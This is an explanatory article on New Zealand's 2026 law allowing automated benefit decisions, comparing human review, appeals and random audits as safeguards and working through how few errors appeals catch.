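New Zealand passed its law in a single day, 29 May 2026, without committee hearings or public submissions, and it took effect on 1 July. Blueprint for Free Speech criticizes the lack of consultation in *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*. The Ministry of Social Development can now approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power" under the provisions the law specifies. The ministry says it won't use generative AI such as ChatGPT, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026).

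The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), an official statement on the bill, describes what the ministry plans to automate. At least once a year, the ministry checks whether people on certain benefits still qualify. It shows them the details it holds and asks if they are correct. If people confirm the details, the software continues the payment. If they don't reply in time, the software suspends the payment, and after eight weeks without contact the ministry normally cancels the benefit.

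People get at least 20 working days' notice where practicable, and can reply online, by phone or by post. Some files go to staff first, such as those of people who have reported no change in their income or certain costs for three years. The ministry must also involve staff substantially in any process whose bias it can't sufficiently reduce.

Louise Upston, the social development minister, said the law would reduce delays, errors and unnecessary debt and let staff spend more time helping people. Her claim is plausible for people who have just confirmed their details, because continuing their payments takes little judgement.

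The critics' objections are about the other decisions. Writing for the Green Party, Menéndez March (2026) compared the law to Robodebt in *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*. Helen White of the opposition Labour Party said officials had blacked out the part of their impact statement that set out the problem the law was meant to solve. In comments on an earlier bill, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025) had asked for a review of the ministry's internal standard on automation before any expansion. By 2026 it supported the stronger safeguards but was still concerned about such a broad power.

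The comparison with Robodebt is fair for the suspensions. A person might not reply because she no longer needs the benefit, or because she is ill or has moved, and the software can't distinguish between these cases. Omega Young lost her benefits in a similar way. Ministry staff could phone people before suspending their benefits, at least those with a serious illness or young children.

### What each protection catches

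| Protection | When it can help | Errors it catches best | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person before the decision | Before any harm | Unusual facts in one case that the software lacked | Those the reviewer has no time or evidence to see |
| Explanation and appeal | Usually after the decision | Those the affected person can recognise and prove | Those affecting people who never complain |
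| Testing the whole system | Before launch and at intervals afterwards | Repeated errors, including ones nobody reports | Rare errors and unusual personal circumstances |

Requiring a person to review a case before the decision is the most expensive protection. A law can reduce the cost by requiring this only where a mistake would do the most harm. Under Nowak's rule for humanitarian aid, software may queue cases for human review but may never reject anyone by itself. Medicare's pilot divides the work in a similar way. Steiger would go further and never let a machine decide, so an official would also have to approve a benefit for Estonian parents that nobody disputes.

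Appeals cost much less because few people use them, which is also their weakness. The share of errors they correct is:

share corrected = n × a × s

Here n is the share of wrongly treated people who learn of the decision and recognise the mistake, a is the share of those who appeal, and s is the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. If n is 60%, a is 20% and s is 70%, appeals correct 42 of the 500 errors, or 8.4%. The agency could truthfully report that 99.6% of its decisions stood, although only 95% were right. If better explanations raised n to 90%, appeals would still correct only 63 errors.

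Appeal rates can be low in practice too. Few of the people the Dutch risk model selected filed an objection, though many would probably have won.

A random check doesn't depend on complaints. If the same agency carefully rechecked 200 randomly chosen decisions, it would find about ten errors and could estimate that between 3% and 9% of all its decisions were wrong. This would directly help only the ten people affected by those errors, but the agency would know to look for the rest.

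Some people can't appeal because they never learn they were considered. Togo's Novissi programme used mobile-phone data to choose poor households for cash payments. Nowak reports that it missed 53% of eligible households in a rural evaluation. A family that got no offer had no refusal letter to contest, so researchers needed survey data to find out how many the programme had missed. The evaluation also supported using the software, because the government's geographic options would have missed 55 to 67%.

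New Zealand could use the same method. The ministry could try to reach a random sample of suspended people by phone or in person and estimate how many still qualified. People who don't answer a review letter because they are in hospital are unlikely to appeal the suspension either, so the number of appeals is a poor measure of how many suspensions were wrong.

Winning an appeal usually corrects only one case, even if the same faulty rule affected thousands. Michigan found most of its false accusations only when lawsuits and federal officials pressured it to review old files. A law could require that whenever an appeal shows a rule or piece of code was wrong, the agency must recheck every decision it affected, including decisions about people who never complained.
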